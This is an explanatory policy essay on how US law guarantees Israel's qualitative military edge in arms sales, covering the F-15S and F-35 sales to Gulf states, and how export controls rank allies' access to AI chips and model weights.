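# Qualitative military edge guarantees and tiered access to AI: can the United States keep some allies ahead of others?

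## How the United States decides what its friends may buy

The United States sells advanced weapons and advanced computer chips to many friendly governments, but it does not treat them all alike. On paper, Israel has the strongest position in weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post, Section 36(h) of the Arms Export Control Act commits the United States to maintaining Israel's qualitative military edge (QME), meaning its superiority over the conventional military threats it faces. When the State Department proposes certain arms sales to other Middle Eastern states, it must declare that the sale will not harm that edge.

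The United States ranked countries differently for access to AI chips. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set how freely each country could buy AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, describes three tiers. Core allies such as Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt from the restrictions, while China, Russia and Iran faced the harshest ones. Some 150 countries fell in between. They included Israel, which has a legal promise of military superiority in its region, and two of that region's richest arms buyers, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

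Those tiers never operated. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed it from the regulations in November 2026. The government kept ranking buyers by other means, mainly approvals for individual countries and companies, and it briefly barred foreign use of two specific models.

The United States has tried to keep Israel ahead in weapons. Whether it can keep some friendly states ahead of others in AI depends on whether an edge guarantee, a legal promise that one ally will stay ahead of others, suits AI, and on how long any lead lasts once capable models spread.

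The Gulf governments' AI plans have given the question some urgency. The Middle East Institute (2026) reports that all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have published national AI strategies, and that Gulf governments hope computing power will give them an advantage in regional and great-power relations. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a similar ambition for AI to succeed oil and gas as the Gulf's source of growth, regime stability and security relevance. These plans depend on American chips, so Washington's export decisions affect them directly.

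### Weapons: the State Department and Congress

Foreign buyers get American weapons by two routes. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to the other government. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells under a State Department license. The Arms Export Control Act governs both, and the Congressional Research Service's guide *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the steps.

The State Department privately informs the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees of a major arms sale 20 to 40 days before it gives Congress formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. A member with serious objections can place a hold, and the department then generally withholds the formal notice by custom, though it may legally go ahead.

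The administration must formally notify Congress of proposed sales worth at least $14 million for major defense equipment or $50 million for other defense articles or services, then wait 30 calendar days before offering the contract or issuing the license. For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the wait is 15 days and the thresholds are $25 million and $100 million. Saudi Arabia and the UAE don't get these terms, so the arms law treats Israel as a closer partner than its Gulf neighbors even apart from the QME.

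If the administration wants to deliver something more capable or more sensitive than the notice described, it must report the change to Congress at least 45 days before delivery and justify it. This requirement lasts ten years from the original notice.

During the waiting period Congress can stop the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has never blocked a sale this way. The president can veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The closest case came in 1986, when both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the Saudis got the remaining Sidewinder and Harpoon missiles. The Congressional Research Service finds that Congress has also influenced the timing and composition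 of other sales, and may have kept presidents from proposing some. Congress can also pass an ordinary law to block or alter a sale at any point before delivery.

A president can avoid the wait by declaring that an emergency requires the sale at once. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this in May 2019 for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress passed three resolutions against parts of the package, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. During the 2026 war with Iran, the exception became almost routine for the region. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it for sales to Israel on March 6 and to the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait on March 19. In early May, Rubio again bypassed the standard review for sales to Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States*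 (2026).

### AI chips, training and model weights

The second channel covers goods such as AI chips. These processors perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and this arithmetic makes up nearly all the work of building and running a modern AI system. The best-known AI chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure it introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 times 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so the product stays the same. The 2023 rule put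 any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

Because TPP adds up across chips, BIS can also use it to measure a whole data center. In November 2026, BIS set a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for data centers that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

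Developers use such clusters to train models. During a training run, which can last for months, thousands of chips process a vast amount of text or other data while a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A cluster of 760 H100s running at full speed for thirty days performs about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The January 2025 rule controlled weights only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times as many.

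Weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, so it matters a great deal where they are stored. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Customers use it over a network without ever receiving the weights, and the provider can cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, and after that neither the developer nor its government can take the model back.

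### Chips: the Commerce Department

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of chips and other goods under US jurisdiction, their later shipment from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, and who will use it. BIS assigns each controlled product a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them. Some exports that would otherwise need a license qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without an application if the parties meet set conditions. If no exception applies, BIS reviews an application case by case and can attach conditions to its approval.

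The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accounts for an export's destination mainly through country groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The A groups contain members of export control regimes and other trusted partners. The D groups contain countries that raise a particular concern, such as missile technology (D:4) or an American arms embargo (D:5). A country can be in both kinds of group. Israel is in D:4 and also in A:6, whose members have fewer privileges than those in A:5.

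In July 2026 BIS was enforcing its license requirement for the most advanced chips on countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It also enforced the requirement on companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. The regulation still required a license for every country, a remnant of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS had narrowed its enforcement through a press release and a guidance document.

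That month BIS also moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, the group of America's closest allies. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), kept the license requirement for chips in general but waived it for the Emirati government and companies on an approved list. The three states then compared as follows.

| Country | Wait after formal notice of a large arms sale | Tier in the January 2025 AI rule | License for the most advanced chips, July 2026 |
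|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 15 days | Middle | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 30 days | Middle | Yes |
| UAE | 30 days | Middle | Yes, except for the government and approved companies |

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the July rule as favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and predicts that both will seek the same treatment. The rule plainly favors the UAE over Saudi Arabia, but the UAE's advantage over Israel is mainly outside chips. The Emirati government and approved companies gained full use of a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers items including military goods and commercial spacecraft, while Israel's place in Country Group A:6 allows only a narrower use of it. Israeli buyers already needed no license for chips.

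The BIS channel is also faster. The UAE rule took effect on July 10, four days before it was published, and BIS did not ask for public comment because the 2018 act exempts it from having to. The act also has no equivalent of the 30-day wait during which Congress can vote down an arms sale. BIS does control some military parts, and large sales of those that count as major defense equipment still go to Congress, but AI chips are not in that category.

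The Bureau of Industry and Security can also change how it judges applications while leaving the license requirement in place, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did for certain chips bound for China. Licenses can carry conditions. The Commerce Department imposed security and reporting requirements when it approved Nvidia processors for the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain in November 2025. Just Security points out that limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centers also rested on licenses, so an exemption from licensing removes those limits too.

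In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored part of that control with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which set the 12-million-TPP threshold. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI.) The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that controlled goods, or the use of them, pass to a forbidden party. It also deleted the classification number for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce channel now ranks countries by their access to hardware and has no separate category for weights.

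### Where the two subjects meet

Specialists on arms sales and specialists on AI export controls have seldom written about each other's subject. One exception is *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a commentary that Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy published after President Trump's Gulf tour of May 2025. It warns that selling hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE "could even violate" the American duty to preserve Israel's edge.

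The commentary makes the point in one sentence, without a legal argument, and it is hard to defend as a claim about procedure. The State Department must give Congress a QME determination when it notifies Congress of certain arms sales under the Arms Export Control Act. BIS licenses chips under a different act, so even a very large chip sale to Riyadh requires no such determination. The point is easier to defend as a claim about the purpose of the QME promise, since the commentary describes the chips as having potential military applications.

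## What the law means by a qualitative military edge

American officials spoke of a "qualitative edge" before they applied the term to Israel. In the early 1970s war planners told Congress that the Warsaw Pact outnumbered American and allied forces in Europe, so the United States needed better equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (2020), the same reasoning suited Israel, which has much less land and far fewer people than its potential enemies and has to rely on better equipment and training.

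### From policy to statute

The policy of keeping Israel militarily ahead took hold after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, but at first it had no basis in statute. Congress came close to writing it into law in 1977, when it provided that American restraint in arms exports must not impair Israel's deterrent strength or undermine the military balance in the Middle East. On April 28, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told a House subcommittee in a written answer that a central aspect of American policy since the 1973 war had been "to ensure that Israel maintains a qualitative military edge," wording that Congress later wrote into law.

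That year the Reagan administration sold AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia over Israel's objections. Haig assured senators that the administration would limit any harm from the sale and "maintain the qualitative edge upon which Israel depends", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Haig tells Senate body of new arrangements with Saudis*.

For the next quarter century Congress dealt case by case with Israel's edge. A Senate staff member told the Congressional Research Service that committee staff and the military discussed it only when a sale raised worries, and that some staff found the resulting assessments too subjective and wanted a regular, more objective review. Representative Howard Berman wrote a requirement for one, and Congress passed it as section 201 of the Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008. The section ordered a recurring assessment of Israel's edge and amended the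 Arms Export Control Act to define the edge and require the QME determination.

Congress legislated on the subject twice more. In July 2012, with much of the Arab world in upheaval, it passed an act on security cooperation with Israel that used the same definition, declared a policy of helping Israel preserve its edge, and required one extra report. The U.S.-Israel Strategic Partnership Act of December 2014 set out what a determination must contain and added a check between the regular reports.

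The 2014 act also dealt with civilian goods with military uses. According to the U.S. Code, Congress directed the president, without setting a deadline, to take steps toward Israel's full use of Strategic Trade Authorization, the license exception on which the UAE has since overtaken Israel.

### The definition, clause by clause

Section 2776(h) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code defines Israel's qualitative military edge as the ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat from a state, a possible coalition of states or a non-state force. Israel must be able to do this with minimal damage and casualties, using military equipment that is technically superior and sufficient in quantity. Because the edge is an ability to win in this way, a count of tanks or aircraft is evidence of it but cannot establish it.

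The definition covers threats from a state, an alliance or an armed group such as Hezbollah in any region, although only sales to Middle Eastern countries require a determination. The threat must be "credible", a word Congress did not define. A neighbor with a large modern air force and no quarrel with Israel might count as a credible threat if the test is capability, but might not if intent also matters.

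The threat must also be "conventional", which excludes nuclear weapons and, in ordinary military usage, chemical and biological ones. Iran's missiles and drones count when they carry ordinary explosives, but a nuclear-armed missile would not.

The phrase "minimal damages and casualties" sets a higher standard than victory. Israel won the 1973 war but lost more than 2,500 soldiers, and a similar war would hardly meet the test. A neighbor's arms purchase can therefore harm the edge even if Israel would still win, for example if the neighbor buys enough accurate missiles to hit Israeli cities and air bases. Congress gave no figure for "minimal" and did not specify whether Israel may suffer more in a war against several states than in one against a militia.

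Under the law, Israel must also be able to win through "superior military means". Congress listed weapons and command, control, communication, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance capabilities among these means, and compared them by their technical characteristics. A neighbor could therefore narrow the gap by buying better sensors and data links for aircraft it already has. The list does not mention skill, although the Congressional Research Service attributes Israel's air superiority to its pilots as well as its planes. Officials can still consider skill because the list is open-ended, but the only comparison Congress spelled out is of equipment.

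Israel must have superior means "in sufficient quantity", so a few excellent machines are not enough. The phrase most naturally means enough to defeat the threat with few losses, so the number Israel needs rises with what its neighbors have. This does not imply a particular ratio. i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) compares the 48 fighters in that sale with Israel's 50, but near-equality in one aircraft type does not show whether Israel meets the test.

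Under the coalition clause, purchases by different states add up, so a sale that looks harmless when officials consider the buyer alone can matter a great deal. In The Jerusalem Post, a retired general who commanded Israel's air force from 2012 to 2017 imagined a Saudi attack in which dozens of F-35s clear the way for 200 to 300 other aircraft, and then an attack by several states with 400 to 600. Officials must judge how far to take this, since the threat has to be credible but the coalition need only be "possible".

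Congress's definition contains no numerical test, no time horizon and no measure of economic strength, so a richer neighbor can outspend Israel for decades without affecting the edge until the money turns into military capability. Congress also did not specify whether Israel must be able to win alone or may count on help from American forces.

The requirement for an American determination also does not cover weapons from other suppliers. Egypt flies French Rafale fighters, whose sale needed no such determination. The fighters can still weaken Israel's edge as Congress defined it, and American officials have to take them into account in the recurring assessment.

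### The determination

The law requires a determination that a sale to another country "will not adversely affect" Israel's edge. This determination is part of the president's formal certification to Congress, so it is required only for sales that meet the dollar thresholds for formal notice. A Gulf state's $13 million order of major defense equipment, for example, doesn't require one. An upgrade to equipment that Congress has already reviewed requires a new determination only if it costs more than the same thresholds.

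Congress gave these duties to the president, who has delegated them. A June 2009 memorandum assigned the recurring assessment to the secretary of state, in coordination with the secretary of defense. Under Secretary of State David Hale told the Senate in September 2020 that, for individual sales, a large group at the Pentagon and the State Department applies technical criteria, weighs what Israel has against what the buyer needs, and makes recommendations to the secretary of state. American and Israeli officials also meet every year, partly in closed session.

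The law does not give Israel a veto or require anyone to consult it. Representative Bradley Schneider introduced a bill in 2020 that would have required consultation, and a similar bill in the previous Congress never reached the floor. In practice, Israel has had a large say. Former Obama administration officials wrote in 2020 that military consultations with Israel on a weapon system typically took several years, and that the two governments finished them before Congress received formal notice.

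Since 2014, a determination on major defense equipment has had to include four things. (Major defense equipment means significant military items that cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce in total.)

- a detailed explanation of how Israel can deal with the buyer's improved capabilities
- a detailed evaluation of how the sale changes the strategic and tactical balance in the region, and of Israel's capacity to respond
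- any new capability or training that Israel may need as a result
- any additional American security assurances to Israel that the sale has prompted, including those that Israel has requested and not yet received

Whether the law allows a sale depends on what counts as an adverse effect on Israel's edge. On a strict reading, any sale that narrows the gap between Israel and the buyer has an adverse effect, so hardly any sale of modern fighters to a neighbor could pass. On a looser reading, a sale has an adverse effect only if Israel could no longer defeat its enemies with little damage and few casualties.

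The looser reading fits the text better. Congress defined the edge as an ability, not a margin, and the 2014 list assumes that the buyer's capabilities will improve. The list also gives officials room to count compensation, meaning the weapons, money or assurances Israel receives when a neighbor's purchase goes ahead. A sale that would harm the edge by itself might then be allowed as part of a package.

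Congress also did not specify what a proposed sale should be compared with. Haig argued in 1981 that Israel would face greater risks if Saudi Arabia had to buy its equipment elsewhere. An official who accepts that argument can compare the sale with a similar purchase from France or China, which makes it look much less harmful than comparing it with no purchase at all.

Separately from any single sale, the president must assess Israel's edge "on an ongoing basis", using methods robust enough to compare data from different years, and must use the results when reviewing arms sales to the region. The first report was due by June 30, 2009, and another is due every four years. Since 2014 the president has also had to re-evaluate the assessment two years after each report and discuss the result with the foreign affairs committees. On that schedule, a report was due around the middle of 2025, and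 the next update is due around the middle of 2027.

Almost all of this is secret. The Congressional Research Service reports that the sales manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages government-to-government arms sales for the Pentagon, allows officials to classify QME determinations. The public gets one sentence in the sale notice. For example, a notice of a Saudi purchase in the Federal Register's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) states that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region." The sentence does not mention Israel or its edge.

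The notice of the Saudi F-35 sale contains the same stock sentence, which would be worded identically whether the analysis behind it was careful or careless. *US claims 48 F-35s to Saudis has no significant impact* (Lerner, 2026), an Israeli commentary, takes the sentence as proof that officials filled in a form and studied nothing. That goes too far, since any study would be classified and Hale described a real staff process. Israel's former air force commander wrote in The Jerusalem Post that the Pentagon's method is "open to broad interpretation" and that Israel does not know the detailed criteria.

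### Who can check it, and what an emergency does

Section 2776 does not give any court, inspector or independent panel the power to review a determination. The only outside check it provides is Congress, which can vote down a sale but has no separate procedure for rejecting the finding about Israel. Courts are unlikely to step in. In *Dickson v. Ford* (1975), a federal appeals court refused to rule on a challenge to military aid for Israel because it considered the matter a political question for the president and Congress. The determination's practical value is that it gives the committees a detailed document to question officials about before a sale goes ahead.

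An emergency declaration removes most of that value but leaves the requirement in place. When the president declares an emergency, the U.S. Code waives "the congressional review requirements of this subsection", meaning the waiting period and the chance to block the sale. The president must still send the certification, with a detailed justification of the emergency. The QME requirement is in a different subsection and applies to "any certification" for a Middle Eastern buyer. On the plain text, each of the emergency sales to Gulf states and Jordan in 2026 still needed a determination, but Congress received it too late to act on it.

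### Other promises to allies

The United States makes several kinds of security promise, and only the edge guarantee depends on what other friendly states may buy.

| Arrangement | Who has it | What the United States promises | Limits what other friendly states may buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defense treaty | NATO members, Japan, South Korea and others | To act if someone attacks the ally | No |
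| Major non-NATO ally status | Israel, Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and others | Easier access to some equipment, loans and joint research | No |
| Taiwan Relations Act | Taiwan | Enough arms for self-defense | No |
| Edge guarantee | Israel | No certified arms sale to a Middle Eastern neighbor that harms Israel's edge | Yes |

A mutual defense treaty covers what the United States will do in a war, not how strong the ally must be. Israel had no such treaty when Congress wrote Israel's edge into law in 2008, and the QME provisions do not commit the United States to fight on Israel's behalf or to sell it anything.

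Major non-NATO ally status gives a country certain privileges but no defense commitment. It does not put Israel ahead of its neighbors, because several of them have it too. In its notice of the Saudi F-35 sale, which Lerner reproduces, the State Department justifies the sale partly by citing Saudi Arabia's status as a major non-NATO ally.

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 governs arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. Under the act, the United States will supply the weapons Taiwan needs to maintain "a sufficient self-defense capability", and the president and Congress decide what it needs. This is close to an access guarantee, a promise of at least a stated level of capability whatever others get. The level Taiwan needs rises as China's forces grow, but the act does not require Taiwan to be superior to China, which would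 be impossible, and it does not limit American sales to Japan or the Philippines.

The United States and Taiwan can fulfill the promise to Taiwan by acting together. The promise to Israel also limits American arms sales to third countries, each of which has its own reasons for wanting the weapons.

Israel is the only ally with a statutory edge. The closest equivalent is section 620C of the Foreign Assistance Act, which covers Greece and Turkey. DSCA's sales manual lists it separately, alongside the QME determination. Section 620C ties American security assistance to preserving the existing balance of military strength between the two countries, so it puts neither ahead.

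The foreign affairs committees may request an analysis of how a sale to any part of the world would affect the relative strength of countries in that region. Officials can reply that a friendly state will fall behind and still go ahead with the sale. They must reach a particular conclusion only where Israel is concerned.

### A friend who turns hostile

A friendly government may buy advanced American weapons that a hostile one later inherits. This nearly happened with Iran's F-16s. The shah ordered 160, but the 1979 revolution came before the United States had delivered any, and Israel eventually took 55. Israel worried again in 2012, when Egypt elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood. But Morsi kept the peace with Israel, and the Egyptian military kept control of its American tanks and aircraft.

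The definition is broad enough to cover such a buyer if officials judge threats by capability. But they make the determination once, before the sale, and the text does not require them to consider who might govern the country in ten or twenty years, even though fighters last longer than that. The former air force commander advises Israeli planners to ignore regimes' current attitudes and focus on their capabilities. An American official who applied that rule would have to treat every fighter sale to the Gulf as a sale to a possible enemy, and could approve few of them without heavy compensation. If a buyer does turn hostile after delivery, the next assessment should record a weaker edge and can influence later sales, but the law provides no remedy for the weapons already delivered.

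Successive administrations have answered this worry by arguing that Arab buyers depend too heavily on American training, spare parts and support to use the weapons against Israel in a sustained campaign, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Legal Requirement to Maintain Israel’s Qualitative Edge*. Iran is a partial counterexample, as it flew American-built F-14s and F-4s through its war with Iraq in the 1980s after Washington had cut off regular support. The argument also applies only to long wars. A buyer with full stocks could do serious harm before shortages began, and the definition allows Israel only minimal damage.

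Another weakness of the law is that a sale to Turkey may not require a QME determination, even though a Turkish attack would plainly count as a threat under the definition. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for taking delivery of Russian air defenses, but by July 2026 a plan to sell it F-35s was emerging over Israel's objections (Eichner, 2026, *Trump's Turkey gamble threatens Israel's military edge*). The determination covers sales to "any country in the Middle East", and Congress did not define the region. The former air force commander regards Turkey as hostile to Israel but concedes that it is "not formally Middle Eastern", and urges Israel to press for its inclusion.

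### A purely defensive system

In January 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of 730 Patriot PAC-3 MSE missiles to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $9.0 billion (DSCA, *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, 2026). These missiles protect the area around them by intercepting incoming missiles and aircraft, and are no use for bombing Israel.

The law has no exemption for defensive weapons, so the sale required a determination that included all four items Congress added in 2014. Even defensive weapons could reduce Israel's edge, which includes the ability to defeat an enemy. In practice that means striking the enemy's air bases and launchers, and good interceptors make those strikes harder. Interceptors could also protect a Saudi force that was attacking Israel.

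However, Iran is the main missile threat in the region, and the interceptors Saudi Arabia bought could reduce the damage from a war in which both Saudi Arabia and Israel were targets. An official who believes that Saudi Arabia will stay friendly can conclude that the sale does not harm Israel's edge and may even help it. An official who disregards intentions, as the former air force commander does, would have to count the sale as a loss, though probably a small one, since a Patriot battery defends a limited area.

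The 1981 AWACS dispute showed that a system can matter even if it cannot attack anyone. The aircraft carried no weapons, but Israel objected to them because they could watch its air force. In 2008 Congress included surveillance alongside weapons in the definition of a qualitative military edge.

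## How the edge is kept when neighbors buy American weapons

The law requires American officials to determine that a sale will not harm Israel's edge, but lets them decide how to ensure this. Since the 1970s they have refused sales, delayed them, sold weaker versions, restricted where and how a buyer may use a weapon, let Israel modify its own equipment, and compensated Israel with other weapons, money or assurances. Most large sales have involved several of these measures.

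The United States can hold a neighbor back by refusing or delaying a sale, selling a weaker version or attaching restrictions, but these limits have tended to weaken as the neighbor made new requests. Modifications and compensation put Israel further ahead, though compensation in weapons also adds to the arms in the region.

### Refusal and delay

The F-35, a stealth fighter whose shape and coating make it hard for radar to detect, is the most advanced fighter the United States exports. For years Washington was unwilling to sell it to any Arab state for fear of upsetting the balance with Israel, according to The War Zone's *F-35 Sale To Saudi Arabia Being Mulled By Trump Admin*. The UAE had long asked for the aircraft, but the Washington Institute, an American research institute, thought the sale might have had no chance before the UAE made peace with Israel in 2020.

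Saudi Arabia had a similar experience in the mid-1980s, when it wanted more F-15s. The Reagan administration expected Congress to resist and did not go ahead, so the kingdom bought Tornado strike aircraft from Britain. The Saudi air force was still flying them in 2026 (Forrester, 2026, *Saudi Arabia’s F-35 option*). The refusal kept Saudi Arabia from getting more F-15s for some years, but its air force grew anyway.

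Refusals of this kind have often turned out to be delays. *Mideast Arms Race*, from the Israeli research institute JISS, recounts that in 2020 the Israeli minister Yuval Steinitz said Qatar and Saudi Arabia would get the F-35 sooner or later if they wanted it and were willing to pay. Six years later the State Department approved a Saudi purchase.

A delay can still give Israel a long lead. Israel received its first F-35s in December 2016. A source in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal* says Saudi Arabia's first aircraft will not arrive for five years, even if it signs a contract soon. Unless another neighbor gets the jet first, Israel will by then have been the only country in the Middle East flying it for about fifteen years, and its pilots have already gained combat experience in that time.

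### The F-15S: a weaker radar and a forbidden base

The F-15S is the clearest example of an export version, a weapon made deliberately less capable for foreign buyers. Saudi Arabia bought 72 of them after the 1991 Gulf War. It was almost identical to the F-15E, the US Air Force's strike version, except for its radar. The F-15E's radar can combine echoes from successive points along the flight path into a detailed picture of the ground, so the crew can pick out targets at night or through cloud. The F-15S's radar produced a coarser picture, so a Saudi crew could carry the same bombs just as far but would have more trouble finding small targets.

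Washington also restricted where the Saudis could keep their F-15s. Tabuk air base is about 200 kilometers from Eilat, Israel, less than fifteen minutes away at a fighter's cruising speed. When the Carter administration sold Saudi Arabia its first F-15s in 1978, it assured Congress that the Saudis would not station them at Tabuk. The same restriction later covered the F-15S. Saudi aircraft would have to fly much farther to reach Israel from other bases, giving Israeli radar more time to spot them.

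These limits ended one by one. In 1978 the Carter administration had also promised not to supply extra fuel tanks that would extend the F-15's range, but the Reagan administration sold them in 1981, in the same package as the AWACS radar aircraft. In 2003, around the time of the American invasion of Iraq, Saudi Arabia moved F-15s to Tabuk, and Israel complained.

The weaker radar was the restriction that lasted longest. In 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of a plan to sell Saudi Arabia 84 new F-15SAs and upgrade its older F-15Ss. The new aircraft had a more modern type of radar than Israel's F-15s had at the time. By 2026 the Saudi air force had its 84 F-15SAs and 65 to 68 upgraded F-15Ss, according to The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026).

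Each of these changes had its own justification, usually a threat from Iran or Iraq. The limits were conditions on particular sales, and the edge guarantee does not oblige later administrations to keep them. Still, with the F-15S, Saudi Arabia got an aircraft it wanted but remained a step behind Israel for most of two decades.

It is hard to say how much the weaker radar contributed to Israel's security. Sargent, writing for a London School of Economics blog, points out that American jets sold to Egypt and Saudi Arabia since the late 1970s have not ended Israel's dominance. But neither country has fought Israel since buying them, so nobody has tested the difference in battle. According to a Washington Institute study, Israel increasingly relies on unacknowledged nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, which would make any one arms sale matter less.

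### Letting Israel modify its own aircraft

The United States has allowed Israel to fit its version of the F-35, the Adir, with Israeli-made weapons systems, and Israel has a dedicated test aircraft for developing new capabilities. Israel can also run its fleet for an extended period without the manufacturer's help or the aircraft's cloud-based support system, according to The War Zone's *Impact Of Selling F-35s To Saudi Arabia On The Region*. Saudi Arabia could not do this because it already depends on contractors to keep its existing fighters flying day to day.

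This arrangement suits Washington because it can sell a neighbor the ordinary aircraft and still tell Israel that Israel's version is better. In November 2025 President Trump said Saudi Arabia's F-35s would be "top of the line" and "pretty similar" to Israel's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A day later, American officials said the Saudi jets would lack some features of Israel's (Stone, 2025, *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia*).

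Both statements could be true. The War Zone thinks it more likely that the administration will sell Saudi Arabia standard F-35As and argue that Israel's additions to its own F-35s preserve its edge. If so, the Saudi F-35 would not be a stripped-down export version like the F-15S.

Outsiders cannot judge how big the difference will be, because much of what Israel has added is secret and neither Washington nor Riyadh has published the full configuration of the Saudi aircraft. An Israeli defense official told the news site Walla that the air force's advantage lies "mainly in the people". If that is right, comparing equipment, the only comparison Congress spelled out in the law, misses much of what keeps Israel ahead.

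### The UAE's F-35s

Before the Saudi sale, the UAE came closer than any other Arab state to buying the F-35. On August 13, 2020, Israel and the UAE announced that they would establish diplomatic relations, and the Emiratis expected the jets as part of the deal. Israel at first opposed the sale to protect its edge, according to the Wilson Center. It dropped the objection after Washington assured it that the edge would remain, according to International Business Times' *US Plans To Sell 50 F-35 Fighters To UAE*. The American and Israeli defense ministers signed a declaration to that effect in October.

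In November the State Department notified Congress of a possible sale of up to 50 F-35As and 54 engines for about $10.4 billion, according to the notice that DefenceTalk reproduces. With drones and munitions, the package totaled about $23 billion.

The conservative Heritage Foundation (2020) defended the package, arguing that the sale would not weaken Israel's edge, that many of the critics' concerns were exaggerated, and that Washington could address the rest through conditions on the sale or other policies.

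In December the Senate rejected an attempt to block the sale. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35* describes this as a vote to approve it, though Congress votes only on whether to block a sale. In January 2021 the two governments finalized letters of agreement, the contracts used for government-to-government sales, and in April the Biden administration confirmed that the sale would proceed.

The UAE never received the F-35s. American officials feared that China could learn about the jet through the UAE's dealings with Chinese companies, above all Huawei, which supplied equipment for the country's 5G network. Washington asked for safeguards of the kind the Heritage Foundation had expected to solve the problem, but the Emiratis objected to the restrictions and suspended the talks in December 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia* notes that the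 UAE's ties to China were still preventing the sale when Trump promised the jet to Saudi Arabia.

The UAE still had American F-35s on its territory. The Wilson Center notes that US squadrons had been flying them in and out of Al-Dhafra air base since April 2019. The deployments gave the UAE some of the aircraft's protection without control over them, and required neither a sale nor a QME determination.

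Concern for Israel's edge had held up the sale of F-35s to the UAE before 2020, but it did not stop the sale once the UAE had made peace with Israel. The administration notified Congress of the sale less than three months after the peace announcement. The later dispute was about keeping American technology from China, a problem that would have existed even without any promise to Israel.

### Saudi Arabia's F-35s

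The Biden administration explored offering Saudi Arabia the F-35 as part of a deal in which the kingdom would establish relations with Israel. Riyadh suspended the talks with Israel after Hamas attacked the country in October 2023, and the wider deal stalled. In early 2025 the Saudis asked President Trump directly for the aircraft, according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

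On November 17, 2025, the day before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, Trump announced that the United States would sell F-35 fighter jets to Saudi Arabia. Israel did not oppose the sale itself but had asked Washington to make it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalizing relations with Israel, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025). The Israeli Air Force, however, objected to the sale in a position paper for Israel's political leaders, according to The EurAsian Times.

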